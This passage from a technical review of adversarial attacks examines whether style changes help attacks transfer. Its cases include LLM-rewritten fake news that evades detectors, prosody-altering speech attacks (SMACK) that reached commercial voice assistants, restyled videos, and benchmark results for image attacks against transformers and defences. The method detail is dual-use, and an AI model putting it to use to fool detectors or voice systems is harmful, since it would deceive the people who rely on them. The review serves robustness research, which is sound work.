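Qi and colleagues chose style because it should be irrelevant to the label. In fake-news detection, though, style is often a real clue, since unreliable outlets tend to use more sensational language. In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) tested what happens when style is misleading. They asked a large language model to rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN and real articles in the style of the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid. They then ran 13 detectors on the same rewritten articles, which were not tuned to any of them.

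The table shows five of the detectors. Each cell gives the F1 score on the original articles, then on the rewritten ones. F1 combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fake articles that the detector flags, and a perfect score is 100.

| Detector | Type | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dEFEND | Recurrent network | 82.6, 70.4 | 70.7, 66.4 | 80.9, 61.8 |
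| SAFE | Convolutional network | 79.9, 71.1 | 70.6, 67.7 | 79.5, 66.3 |
| SentGCN | Graph network | 80.8, 67.0 | 69.3, 63.7 | 79.7, 63.0 |
| RoBERTa | Fine-tuned language model | 87.4, 76.2 | 74.1, 71.0 | 82.1, 52.5 |
| LLaMA2-13B | Prompted language model | 63.2, 33.2 | 53.5, 25.8 | 71.0, 32.6 |

All 13 detectors did worse on the rewritten articles in all three data sets. LLaMA2-13B had the largest drop, losing 38.3 points on LUN, more than half of its original score.

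Among the text attacks, this one comes closest to testing transfer between architectures, although it doesn't use a surrogate or search for a successful example, as a transfer attack usually would. One change of style misled recurrent, convolutional, graph and transformer networks, so these detectors seem to rely on some of the same stylistic clues. The result resembles what Geirhos and colleagues found with repainted photographs, and it conflicts with the assumption that style features are specific to one network.

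The effect varies by dataset. The ten detectors trained on the task lost between 2.6 and 5.9 points on GossipCop and between 13.1 and 31.8 on LUN. Style may predict the label better in LUN, which would lead detectors to rely on it more.

Some of the drop may come from changes in content. A language model might exaggerate a true story until it is no longer true when rewriting it for a tabloid, or tone down the false claim in a false story when rewriting it for CNN. Wu and colleagues found that language models generally preserve content when they change an article's tone. But the three prompted models, which were not trained on these data sets, had the largest drops on two of the three data sets. They may associate sensational language with falsehood in general, or the rewriting may have changed some of the facts they were judging.

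In the test, both real and fake articles were rewritten, whereas a publisher of fake news would rewrite only the fake ones. The drop in F1 therefore includes both fake articles that escaped detection and real articles that the detectors wrongly flagged.

#### Training a detector to ignore style

*A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024) notes that surprisingly few researchers have used style transfer to make text models more robust, although the approach is popular in computer vision. SheepDog, a detector by Wu and colleagues, is one example. For each training article, they ask a language model for one version in the tone of a reliable source ("neutral" or "objective and professional") and one in the tone of an unreliable source ("sensational" or "emotionally triggering"). They then train the detector with a loss that is small when all three versions get the same prediction:

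$$\mathcal{L}_{style} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[D(\tilde{y}_R, \tilde{y}) + D(\tilde{y}_F, \tilde{y})\right]$$

Here ỹ is the prediction for the original article, and ỹ_R and ỹ_F are the predictions for the reliable and unreliable versions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more.

A second term requires correct predictions for the original articles. As in the method of von Kügelgen and colleagues, this term prevents the model from giving every input the same output. SheepDog also learns to predict why an article is fake, for example because it lacks credible sources. A language model supplies these reasons for the training articles, which is meant to make the detector rely on content.

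Wu and colleagues report that SheepDog is significantly more robust to changes of style than earlier detectors on all three data sets. The training versions of the articles vary in general tone, while the attack versions imitate named publishers, so the test doesn't just repeat the training prompts. But language models wrote both sets, and a human writer might disguise fake news in ways that neither set includes.

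### Changing how a sentence sounds

A recording of speech contains words, a speaker's voice and prosody, which is the pitch, rhythm and loudness of the speech. Which of these counts as content depends on the system under attack. A speech recognizer turns sound into text, so its output should depend only on the words. A speaker recognizer identifies who is talking, so its output should depend on the voice and not on the words. Prosody is the safest choice for style because changing it should not change either system's output.

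Prosody and words are not fully separate. In Mandarin, for example, a change of pitch can turn one word into another, so an attack on a Mandarin recognizer would have to leave some aspects of pitch unchanged.

In *SMACK*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2023) attacked both kinds of system by changing prosody. They call prosody a "semantic" attribute, although changing it is meant to leave the meaning unchanged. To show how much prosody can vary, they use three recordings of the question "will you tell me why". The word "tell" lasts 167 milliseconds in the angry version, 186 in the happy one and 225 in the sad one.

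SMACK separates prosody from the other features of speech by regenerating the recording. A generative network takes the original recording and a list of numbers that controls the prosody in detail, and produces the same words with a different delivery. The attacker searches for a list that makes the target system produce a chosen wrong output. The search starts with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a set of candidate lists and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. It can also insert or delete entries, because longer sentences need longer lists. The attacker then refines the best candidates using gradients estimated from the target's outputs.

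When the target is a speech recognizer, the attacker sees only its transcripts. SMACK judges how close a transcript is to the desired one by comparing how they sound. If the attacker wants "open the door", a transcript of "open the floor" is closer than "turn it off". This comparison lets the search move toward the desired transcript even before any word is exactly right.

Yu and colleagues' attack had an average success rate of 84.9% against five speech recognizers and 99.2% against two speaker recognizers. Most of the 168 people in a listening study found the recordings more natural than those from two attacks that add noise. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) later repeated the attack on DeepSpeech 2, a speech recognizer, and got a similar success rate of 87.6%. But recordings that sound natural to people can still be easy for a machine to detect. The paper's detector caught about 96%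 of the successful recordings while wrongly rejecting 1% to 5% of normal ones.

#### Whether SMACK transfers

SMACK hides its attack in the style of the speech and succeeds by querying its target. Later papers differ on whether it transfers. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) played SMACK recordings aimed at Google's speech-to-text service to other commercial voice-control systems. Some of the recordings also worked on those systems, and a few temporarily compromised Samsung's assistant, Bixby. However, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, list SMACK as non-transferable in a table comparing 11 methods.

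The two may be describing different things. Jin and colleagues classify the SMACK method, which tunes each recording to one target and has no step designed to help it fool others. The survey tested finished recordings and found that some also worked on other targets. So SMACK can transfer, but that doesn't show that prosody caused the transfer. Comparing the two approaches would require a similar test of attacks that add noise to the same sentences and aim at the same commands.

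#### Style that resists small changes

Prosody also shows that style features can be robust. *Pitch Imperfect* (2025) describes a detector that recognizes artificially generated speech from its prosody. The researchers added faint noise to generated recordings to make another detector, RawNet2, misclassify them. The noise brought RawNet2's accuracy close to zero but barely affected the prosody detector.

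This is also a small transfer test, since the noise was designed to fool RawNet2 and failed against the prosody detector, which uses different features. A network that relies on pitch and rhythm may be hard to fool with faint noise because changing them takes a larger change in the sound. But an attacker could still target the prosody detector directly by altering the prosody, the method SMACK uses.

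*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) combines a change of style with added noise. In its scenario, an attacker offers a service that changes the speed or pitch of recordings, which provides an excuse to alter them. The customer expects the recording to sound different, and the attacker adds noise that makes a speech recognizer transcribe it incorrectly.

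#### Attacks on the words

Other speech attacks use content. *Phonemic Adversarial Attack against Audio Recognition in Real World* (2022) builds its noise from phonemes, the basic sounds that make up words. Because all recordings in a language use the same phonemes, noise computed on a few examples can work on many other recordings. This property is called universality and is distinct from transferability, which is an attack's ability to work on many models.

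Jin and colleagues designed AudioShield to protect phone calls from automated surveillance. The user doesn't know which speech recognizer an eavesdropper has and can't send it queries, so the protection has to transfer. AudioShield uses an autoencoder to compress the speech into a code, adds a fixed perturbation to the code and turns the result back into sound. The listener should still understand the speaker, but the recognizer should produce the wrong text.

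The researchers compute the perturbation on one local recognizer. They minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}_{ASR}(f(x'), t)\right]$$

where f is the local recognizer, x′ is the altered version of a recording x, and t is a fixed text that the recognizer should output for every recording. A further step draws the perturbation toward the features of that text in the autoencoder's code. Jin and colleagues expect these features to be robust and therefore to carry over to other recognizers.

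In direct tests of transfer, AudioShield succeeded more than 75% of the time on each of seven speech recognizers. These included commercial services from Google, Amazon, iFlytek and Alibaba, and two systems that use large language models. On the four commercial services, it beat AdvDDoS, an earlier transferable attack, by 5.5 to 27.9 percentage points. When the researchers played the recordings through the air, the average success rate was 69%.

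These rates count any sufficiently wrong transcript, so they can't be compared with SMACK's rates for chosen commands. AudioShield's lead over AdvDDoS also doesn't isolate the effect of the content features, because AudioShield changes the autoencoder's code while AdvDDoS adds noise to the sound. Still, AudioShield is the clearest attempt among these attacks to improve transfer by using content features. Its perturbation can also change style, however, because the code contains both voice and prosody and the objective doesn't keep either fixed.

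Jin and colleagues describe research on transferable attacks against speech recognition as in its infancy. Only four of the 11 methods in their table, including their own, are designed to transfer.

### Keeping the style steady from frame to frame

An attacker can restyle a video with style transfer methods for images, since each frame is an image. But if the attacker restyles every frame separately, a shirt might be orange in one frame and brown in the next. People would see flicker, and a defense that compares neighboring frames could detect it. Flicker might also affect the content, since video classifiers use changes over time to recognize actions.

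Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *StyleFool*, handle this by adding a penalty to the style transfer loss of Gatys and colleagues. The new term compares each restyled frame with the one before it:

$$L_{temporal} = \frac{1}{HWC}\, O_{i+1}\,\|x^{s}_{i+1} - \mathcal{W}(x^{s}_{i})\|^2$$

Here x^s_i is restyled frame i, and H, W and C are the frame's height, width and number of color channels. The function 𝒲 shifts each pixel of frame i to its position in frame i + 1, using optical flow, an estimate of the motion between the frames. The mask O leaves out areas that can't be compared, such as a wall that was hidden behind a person in the previous frame.

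For example, suppose a shirt moves three pixels to the right between two frames. The penalty allows this movement but discourages the shirt's color from changing, so a part of the shirt at column 50 in the first frame should have the same color at column 53 in the second. If its red value drops from 180 to 150, the squared difference adds 900 to the sum before the division.

#### How StyleFool finds an adversarial video

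The attacker first chooses a style image. For an untargeted attack, this is the image whose three main colors are closest to those of the video's first frame, so that the result looks natural. For a targeted attack, the image must also come from the desired class, and the attacker prefers one that the target classifier labels with high confidence when the image fills every frame.

In StyleFool, the attacker restyles the video, then queries the target with slightly different versions and uses the scores to estimate a gradient. The final video must stay close to the restyled one but need not stay close to the original, so StyleFool is an unrestricted attack that disguises its changes as a change in style.

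Cao and colleagues tested StyleFool on C3D and I3D, two networks that label the action in a short clip. They used clips from UCF-101 and HMDB-51, which cover 101 and 51 actions. Every attack succeeded within the limit of 300,000 queries. The average number of queries ranged from 1,526 to 6,643 for untargeted attacks and from 23,556 to 65,066 for targeted ones.

The temporal penalty appears to help StyleFool evade detection. A detector that looks for inconsistency between frames scored between 92% and 99% on three noise attacks but between 52% and 58% on StyleFool, on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

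In one study, people rated 51% of the attacked videos as natural, compared with 57% of the originals. But they weren't asked which action they saw, so the results don't establish that the content stayed the same.

#### What the video results reveal about transfer

In the untargeted attack, C3D mislabeled more than half of the restyled UCF-101 videos before the query search began. In a small pilot study of restyling without queries, the figure was about 75%. The attacker had chosen these styles by color, without information from the target, so this is evidence that large style changes can mislead an unseen network. But C3D mislabels 15.1% of the unaltered videos in UCF-101, and Cao and colleagues don't say whether they excluded those.

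Another experiment tested whether attacks carry over from I3D to C3D. It used adversarial videos computed on I3D with V-BAD, an attack that adds noise, as starting points for an attack on C3D. The table compares the average number of queries this approach needed with the averages for StyleFool and for a similar search without restyling. All the attacks are targeted.

| Starting point for the attack on C3D | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 |
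|---|---|---|
| No restyling and no surrogate | More than 209,847 | More than 96,563 |
| Noise attack computed on I3D | 130,116 | 75,756 |
| Restyled video | 65,066 | 35,232 |

The adversarial videos made on I3D needed fewer queries than a search without a surrogate, so some of their effect probably transferred. Cao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that adversarial videos do not transfer, because these still needed many queries. The restyled videos were much better starting points. Cao and colleagues suggest that matching Gram matrices brings a video closer to the target class in the features of many networks, while an attack on a surrogate only has to change that surrogate's output.

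This explanation reverses the argument for StyLess, because it treats style as something networks share. The evidence for it is indirect, because the table measures how many queries remain, not how many videos fool C3D immediately. The restyled videos also have no pixel budget, and the attacker has already queried C3D to choose the style image. Fewer remaining queries could therefore reflect a larger change to the video or better information about the target.

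#### Restyling one region at a time

StyleFool applies one style to the whole frame, which can produce obvious errors such as green skin. *LocalStyleFool* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides the frame into regions, such as a person and the background, and gives each its own style. It finds the regions in the first frame with the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects, and follows them through the video with a tracking model. The styles come from corresponding regions of another video. In a targeted attack, that video belongs to the class the attacker wants the network to predict.

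The attacker uses a local ResNet-50 image classifier to choose which regions to restyle, combining a map of the areas that most affect the classifier's output with the size of each region. This step assumes that image and video classifiers are sensitive to similar areas. That is a weaker assumption than that the attack itself transfers, because the attacker can correct a poor choice of region with more queries.

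LocalStyleFool also succeeded on every video, and its main benefit is a more natural result. It used fewer queries than StyleFool in four of eight comparisons on UCF-101 and HMDB-51 and more in the other four. The success rates again apply to the network that the attacker queried. (Cao and colleagues call these networks "surrogate models", but they are the targets of the attack.)

### Avoiding style to gain transfer

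None of these text, speech or video attacks reduces its reliance on style in order to transfer better. One reason may be that the other media lack a good equivalent of the pixel budget. A reader can see any changed word, and a listener can often hear added noise. An attacker who can't hide a change has good reason to make a noticeable one that seems natural, such as a change of style.

StyLess would be easiest to adapt to speech. Speech recognizers often work on a spectrogram, which records how strong each frequency is at each moment. An attacker could make many versions of a recognizer by changing the mean and spread, measured over time, of its early channels, then use those versions to compute the noise. A channel's average over a recording partly reflects the voice and the microphone, while the words depend more on how the sound changes from moment to moment. The separation would be imperfect,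 but closer to that in images than anything available for text.

In a comparison of surrogates for text, SheepDog could take the place of the network trained on repainted photographs. An attacker could compute word replacements on SheepDog and on an ordinary detector that uses the same language model, then try both sets on other detectors. All 13 detectors did worse on the rewritten articles, so they seem to share a weakness to changes in tone. The replacements from SheepDog would probably transfer worse, because an attack that ignores tone would not exploit that weakness.

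## Do the gains hold across architectures?

Liang and Xiao report success rates for StyLess only on convolutional targets, and the ordinary networks in Ge and colleagues' main tests of STM are also convolutional. These targets share much of their design with the surrogate, so the gains might not carry over to vision transformers. Wang and colleagues test STM more widely, on the seven target networks from their MI-FGSM test plus five defenses. The other settings are unchanged (1,000 images, a budget of 16, ten steps and ResNet-50 as the surrogate). The test is standardized but not independent, since two of STM's creators belong to the group. The tables don't include StyLess.

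### STM on convolutional networks, transformers and defenses

The table gives success rates in percent for STM and for MI-FGSM, the attack that STM builds on.

| Target | Type | MI-FGSM | STM | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 57.9 | 90.2 | 32.3 |
| MobileNet-v2 | Convolutional | 53.4 | 88.9 | 35.5 |
| Inception-v3 | Convolutional | 37.4 | 88.3 | 50.9 |
| ViT | Transformer | 14.5 | 56.7 | 42.2 |
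| PiT | Transformer | 22.5 | 73.0 | 50.5 |
| Visformer | Transformer | 26.2 | 80.3 | 54.1 |
| Swin | Transformer | 28.1 | 77.5 | 49.4 |
| AT | Defense | 40.6 | 49.0 | 8.4 |
| HGD | Defense | 17.9 | 82.7 | 64.8 |
| Randomized smoothing | Defense | 27.4 | 41.8 | 14.4 |
| NRP | Defense | 58.5 | 79.3 | 20.8 |
| DiffPure | Defense | 13.3 | 43.6 | 30.3 |

STM's advantage over MI-FGSM extends to transformers. Its average success rate is 89.1% on the three convolutional networks and 71.9% on the four transformers, compared with 49.6% and 22.8% for MI-FGSM. The gain in percentage points is larger on transformers, but MI-FGSM also failed more often there. Relative to MI-FGSM, STM cuts the failure rate by 78% on convolutional networks and 64% on transformers. Visformer, which combines convolutions with attention, was the easiest transformer to fool, and the plainer ViT was the hardest.

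Against the defenses, STM averages 59.3% and MI-FGSM 31.5%. AT is an adversarially trained network. HGD and NRP are networks that clean an image before a classifier labels it. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. DiffPure adds noise to the image, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation.

These rates, like those in Ge and colleagues' tests, include errors that the attacks did not cause. Even I-FGSM, the weakest attack overall, scores 39.7% against AT, so probably only about nine points of STM's 49.0% are real improvement. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the adversarially trained network mislabelled 22.2% of the unaltered images and 22.9% of those attacked with DI, so the attack had almost no effect.

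Results against defenses also depend on which perturbations each defense learned to remove. Zhao and colleagues found that NRP, trained on smooth, large-scale perturbations, removed these well but failed against fine-grained ones. DiffPure, which works with fine random noise, had the opposite weakness. A high score against one defense may therefore reflect how coarse a perturbation is more than whether it acts on content.

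### What other attacks achieve without restyling

Wang and colleagues rank attacks by their average over all 13 targets, including ResNet-50 itself. STM averages 73.0%, fifth among 19 input transformations. It is ahead of the frequency-domain attack (68.7%), just behind block shuffling (74.0%) and warping (74.4%), and far behind OPS (91.2%). The next table excludes ResNet-50, which lowers the averages but leaves these five attacks in the same order. It also includes two attacks that do not transform the image's appearance.

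| Attack | What it does at each step | Convolutional (%) | Transformers (%) | Defenses (%) | All 12 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Uses the current image | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 | 33.1 |
| GRA | Averages gradients at nearby points | 83.3 | 63.0 | 56.6 | 65.4 |
| MEF | Searches for a flat region of the loss | 93.6 | 81.6 | 60.3 | 75.7 |
| DEM | Resizes several copies | 91.1 | 65.3 | 50.2 | 65.5 |
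| Frequency-domain attack | Rescales frequency components | 86.1 | 67.8 | 53.1 | 66.3 |
| STM | Restyles the image | 89.1 | 71.9 | 59.3 | 70.9 |
| BSR | Shuffles and rotates blocks | 94.4 | 77.1 | 54.3 | 71.9 |
| DeCoWA | Warps the image | 96.9 | 70.5 | 60.5 | 72.9 |
| L2T | Chooses combinations of transformations | 93.3 | 79.6 | 59.2 | 74.5 |
| OPS | Combines transformations with random perturbations | 98.7 | 94.8 | 82.0 | 90.4 |

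STM, BSR and DeCoWA are effectively tied. Their average success rates differ by only two points, and with 1,000 images, a rate near 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. An attacker can therefore do as well by warping an image or scrambling its layout as by restyling it. OPS's 19.5-point lead over STM suggests that combining varied transformations matters a great deal. Style could still contribute to that lead, since some of those transformations may alter color or contrast.

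STM ranks higher among the input transformations on harder targets. It is seventh on convolutional networks, fifth on transformers and third on defenses, where it ties with L2T. This fits Ge and colleagues' finding that STM's lead was largest on hardened networks, and it might mean that restyling has an effect that moving pixels around does not.

But STM also adds random noise to every copy, and GRA's results suggest that the noise may explain much of this. GRA averages the gradients of points sampled near the current image and dampens changes of direction. Without any restyling, it scores 49.7% against AT, 43.1% against randomized smoothing and 41.3% against DiffPure, close to STM's 49.0%, 41.8% and 43.6%. Randomized smoothing and DiffPure both add noise, so a perturbation computed on noisy copies should survive them better.

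Over all 12 targets, GRA achieves about 85% of STM's gain over MI-FGSM. The remaining 5.5 points of STM's gain could come from restyling, from mixing in the original photograph, or from the four classifiers that Ge and colleagues used to fine-tune the style network. One of those classifiers was Inception v3, which is also a target here. STM's lead over the frequency-domain attack is 5.2 points on Inception v3 but only 1.4 on VGG-16 and 2.5 on MobileNet-v2. If Wang and colleagues used the fine-tuned style network, information about Inception v3 may have increased STM's lead on that target. That can't explain STM's lead of 1.8 to 6.0 points on the transformers, which weren't used in the fine-tuning.

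MEF outperforms STM on all three groups without changing style, shape or layout. Wang and colleagues warn that comparing attacks from different categories can mislead, partly because an attacker can combine them. Still, MEF's success is easier to explain by flatness than by style.

### Targeted attacks

The benchmark doesn't support Ge and colleagues' claim that STM also excels at targeted attacks. With 300 steps, STM made the surrogate, ResNet-50, give the chosen label 99.9% of the time. The average over the 12 other targets was 10.7%, with 17.0% on convolutional networks, 13.7% on transformers and 4.6% on defenses. The published average of 17.6% is higher because it includes the surrogate. On the same 12 targets, BSR reached 17.2%, DeCoWA 17.4% and L2T 53.0%.

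In the untargeted test, L2T had led STM by less than four points. When many attacks succeed most of the time, their success rates are close together, and real differences are hard to see. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 black-box attacks, recommends targeted attacks and other hard settings for this reason.

STM's low success rate on targeted attacks suggests that its perturbations mostly disrupt the evidence for the original label. Zhao and colleagues argue that an untargeted attack can succeed by exploiting a model's sensitivity to small variations, whereas a targeted attack has to represent the chosen class. If STM worked by changing content features that most networks share, it should be able to add some recognizable content of the chosen class. However, STM has no step designed for targeted attacks, so its low rate is weak evidence against a role for content.

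### Unequal computation

STM computes 20 gradients per step and MI-FGSM computes one, which partly explains STM's large lead. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much computation an attack uses, but their own tables of success rates don't list it.

Zhao and colleagues show that the number of copies used per step can change which attack looks better. They attacked ResNet-50 with images computed on Inception v3. Variance tuning, the newer method, succeeded 68.62% of the time with 20 copies per step. DI succeeded 65.38% of the time with one copy and 76.46% with 20. Among the five input augmentations in their study, DI and TI, which resize or shift the image, consistently did better than methods that scale pixel values, add noise or blend in another image.

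The same effect appears in Wang and colleagues' results. DI in its usual form averages 49.6% over all 13 targets, while Admix, which uses several copies, averages 56.6%. DEM, which is essentially DI with several resized copies, averages 68.1%. It does slightly better than STM on convolutional networks, but STM is ahead by 6.6 points on transformers and 9.1 on defenses. Any advantage of restyling over plain resizing is therefore more likely to show on transformers and defenses.

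Zhao and colleagues attribute DI's success to greater input diversity, which they measure by how much an augmentation changes the surrogate's score for its top label. The average change was 0.23 for DI, 0.0017 for TI and −0.035 for Admix, which they rank as the least diverse of the five. But Admix's change is larger in magnitude than TI's and has the opposite sign, so their ranking mixes the amount of diversity with how well the augmentation preserves the label. STM's results suggest that both matter, and a good explanation would require measuring them separately.

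Giving every attack the same number of steps can also be unfair. Zhao and colleagues found that momentum attacks reach their best transfer within ten steps, while input augmentations need more, so they gave the augmentations 50. Wang and colleagues stopped every untargeted attack after ten steps, so STM and its closest rivals may not have reached their best transfer.

Suya and colleagues go further and argue that attacks should be compared at equal running time. In their targeted tests on DenseNet-201, a combination of momentum and DI did slightly worse than a slower attack when both ran for 100 steps. When both ran for 30 minutes per batch of images, the combination did better because it could take nearly twice as many steps as the slower attack. Its success rate rose from below 20% at the usual stopping point to nearly 80%.

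An attacker also can't tell from the surrogate when to stop an attack. Suya and colleagues found that attacks fooled the surrogate almost every time within a few steps, while success on the target kept rising long afterwards. Against one adversarially trained target, however, success peaked at around ten steps even though the surrogate's loss kept increasing. The best number of steps for STM could therefore differ between an ordinary transformer and an adversarially trained network.

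### Weak baselines

A method that greatly improves a weak attack may add nothing to a strong one. Li and colleagues tested this in their benchmark, TA-Bench, with a perturbation budget of 8 and 100 steps. They first tried many combinations of standard methods for improving transfer. The best combination added noise, dropped random patches of the perturbation, resized and shifted the image, and used a variant of momentum. They then added more elaborate methods to plain I-FGSM or to this combination.

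The table gives the targets' average accuracy in percent, so a lower number means a stronger attack. FIA is the feature-importance attack discussed earlier, and NAA is a related method that estimates how much each unit contributes to the output.

| Added method | With I-FGSM | With the stronger combination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.58 | 42.42 |
| FIA | 80.07 | 54.14 |
| NAA | 72.65 | 42.60 |

NAA improves I-FGSM by almost 19 points but does not improve the stronger combination, and FIA makes that combination worse. More augmentation can also weaken the attack. Adding scaled copies to the best combination raised the targets' accuracy to 43.12%, and adding Admix raised it to 44.11%. Li and colleagues suspect that the images had become too distorted.

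When Liang and Xiao added StyLess to fairly strong baselines, it still produced gains, but smaller ones. Those baselines included resized, shifted and scaled copies, but not noise or dropped patches. Noise is the more important omission because StyLess also adds randomness, so the two may have the same effect. StyLess is not in TA-Bench's comparison of altered surrogates or among the 23 attacks that Zhao and colleagues tested.

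Zhao and colleagues provide a baseline for Liang and Xiao's Google Cloud Vision experiment. Both groups counted any change in the service's top label as a success. In Zhao and colleagues' test, plain PGD computed on ResNet-50 succeeded on 55 of 100 images, and DI on 65. Liang and Xiao's 85.2% for StyLess with MTDSI is well above both, but plain PGD alone reached more than half that rate. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different images and Google may have changed the service in between.

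### Old target sets

Convolutional networks differ widely in how well they resist transferred attacks. In one of TA-Bench's tests, Li and colleagues used ResNet-50 to compute an attack that sends more of the gradient through the skip connections, and they tested it only on images that every target had classified correctly. The attack fooled VGG-19 97.3% of the time and Inception v3 92.1% of the time. The rates were lower on the newer convolutional networks ConvNeXt (71.5%) and EfficientNetV2 (70.6%), and lower still on the transformers ViT, DeiT and Swin (around 52%). High success on VGG or Inception therefore does not show that an attack works on newer convolutional networks, let alone on transformers.

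The ranking of attacks can also change with the surrogate. With I-FGSM as the base attack, FIA was better than NAA when the surrogate was ResNet-50 or VGG-19, but NAA was better with each of the eight other surrogates. A researcher who tested only those two traditional networks would have picked the worse method for the other eight.

Old and new networks differ in training as well as architecture. In TA-Bench, ViT, DeiT and BEiT have the same architecture but were trained differently, and they perform quite differently as surrogates. With an attack designed for transformers, the targets' average accuracy was 35.9% when the surrogate was ViT and 18.6% when it was DeiT. Differences in training may therefore partly explain why attacks seem not to transfer between architectures. Wang and colleagues advise researchers to use the updated ResNet weights in a popular software library, because the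 newer training makes these networks more robust.

Some experiments also skip steps that a deployed system would perform. Li and colleagues found that the usual resizing and cropping raised the targets' average accuracy from 86.2% to 87.8% under an I-FGSM attack from ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues point out that some studies never save their adversarial images as ordinary picture files. Saving rounds each pixel value to a whole number, which could remove part of a very fine perturbation.

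### Augmentations that change color

*The Ultimate Combo* (Yun, Weingarten and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest comparison that includes style transfer. It tests 46 image augmentations on 18 models, using ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve of the augmentations change color, and six change style, including one that repaints the image in the style of a Picasso self-portrait. The others include filters, deletions, mixtures and spatial changes.

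Yun and colleagues found that simple color changes, such as conversion to gray, performed about as well as the best earlier attacks. Against adversarially trained models, the color changes did better than those attacks while taking less time to run, so extra computation can't explain the advantage.

The effect of a gray copy on the attack can be worked out exactly. Each pixel has red, green and blue values, and the conversion replaces all three with a weighted average:

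$$v = \omega_R x_R + \omega_G x_G + \omega_B x_B$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1. Let g_R, g_G and g_B be the loss gradients at the network's three input channels. Because every channel receives v, the gradient for the original red value is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_R} = \omega_R\,(g_R + g_G + g_B)$$

and the formulas for green and blue differ only in the weight. All three gradients therefore have the same sign.

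Suppose a pixel has red, green and blue values of 100, 150 and 200, and the three gradients are 0.6, −0.5 and 0.2. If these gradients came from a color image, FGSM with a step of 16 would change the pixel to 116, 134 and 216, which makes it more purple. If they came from a gray copy, they would be added together, giving 0.3. Multiplying that sum by the grayscale weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 gives gradients of 0.09, 0.18 and 0.03 for the original values. All three are positive, so FGSM would change the pixel to 116, 166 and 216. An attack computed only on gray copies can therefore lighten or darken a pixel but can't push its color channels in opposite directions.

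Gray copies thus prevent an attack from exploiting color, which is one style feature, and the good results give some support to the idea behind StyLess. The support is limited because the attack can still exploit contrast and texture. Yun and colleagues also combined the color changes with standard augmentations, so the final perturbation did not come from gray copies alone. They argue instead that the benefit comes from augmentations smoothing the surrogate's gradients.

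The strongest attack combines many augmentations and fools adversarially trained ImageNet models 91.8% of the time on average, compared with at most 82.5% for earlier attacks. The augmentations mostly run in parallel, each producing its own copies of the image. Three augmentations with five copies each give 15 copies in parallel, while applying them one after another would give 125. Even in parallel, every added augmentation requires more gradients. The finding that more augmentations almost never reduce transfer may therefore partly reflect averaging over more gradients.

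### Attacks computed on transformers

Attacks seem to transfer more easily from transformers to convolutional networks than in the other direction. Li and colleagues computed the skip-connection attack on both ViT and ResNet-50. From ViT, it fooled the five convolutional networks between 62.8% and 71.7% of the time. From ResNet-50, it fooled the four transformers between 51.7% and 63.2% of the time. Over all nine unseen targets, the averages were 71.2% for ViT and 68.0% for ResNet-50, so ViT's overall advantage is small.

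Wang and colleagues tested ten attacks designed for transformers. These attacks change how gradients pass through attention layers, drop or rearrange patches, or vary the surrogate's internal connections. The strongest, LL2S, fooled the four convolutional networks 84.3% of the time on average and the three other transformers 85.8% of the time. Among other changes, it randomly reorders attention heads, the parallel units that relate patches to one another. It therefore gains from varied surrogates, much as StyLess does, but it doesn't vary style. None of the ten attacks separates style from content, and the benchmark does not include STM with a transformer surrogate.

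StyLess could work on a transformer, because the patches can serve as positions. The attacker would change each channel's mean and spread over all the patches after an early layer. A transformer's own normalization instead standardizes the channels within each patch, which leaves some information about each channel's average over the image. Many transformers also have an extra element that gathers information for the final label, and the attacker would probably have to leave it out of the statistics. Only an experiment could show whether the altered models would still recognize the image.

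### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and text together and can, for example, answer a question about a photograph. Wang and colleagues' review describes several ways to make attacks transfer between such models. Some augment the image while keeping it matched to its caption. VLATTACK searches for changes to the image and the text together. Many of these models learned to place matching images and captions close together in a shared feature space, so other attacks try to separate the two, which may affect several models.

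The review does not describe any of these methods as isolating style. It mentions StyleAdv, an attack that perturbs a model's internal representation of style to exploit the model's reliance on texture, but discusses it under transfer between kinds of image. StyleAdv also takes the opposite approach to StyLess. In their CLIP experiments, Springer and colleagues improved transfer considerably by using slightly robust surrogates, but they did not separate style from content either.

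With vision-language models, what counts as content depends on the question, a difficulty that ImageNet classifiers mostly avoid. The color of an animal's fur is mostly style if the question is what animal is in the picture, but it is the answer if the question is what color the animal is. A researcher could use this to test what a perturbation changes by computing an attack on an image classifier, showing the result to an unseen vision-language model, and asking one question about the object and another about its color. A perturbation that acts on content should cause more errors on the object question than one that acts on color. The two questions would have to be equally hard on unaltered images.

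### A controlled test of style

To isolate style, an experimenter would have to change it while holding constant everything else that helps transfer. The experimenter could extend the earlier idea of comparing restyled and warped copies to four kinds of copy: noisy only, noisy and restyled, noisy and warped, and all three together. The rest of STM's procedure would stay the same. The experimenter would adjust the restyling and warping until a separate set of classifiers recognized all the altered copies equally often, and could not use any of the target networks for this adjustment or for training the style network.

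The experimenter would run each version on an older convolutional network, a newer one and a transformer, and test it on unseen networks of all three types. The experiment would use only images that every target labels correctly before the attack. Each version would run until its success rate levelled off, and the experiment would include targeted attacks.

If restyled copies transferred better than warped ones from all three surrogates, style would be the likely cause. If the two did equally well and both beat noise, the benefit would come from variety among the copies. If restyling helped only when the surrogate was convolutional, that would suggest it corrects a weakness of those surrogates, such as a reliance on texture. Testing copies that were both restyled and warped would show whether the two changes contribute separately. If the combination did no better than either change alone,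 the two would probably help in the same way.

The control for StyLess would again add random noise to the surrogate's feature maps, with ten altered models per step, and would be tested on the same range of networks.

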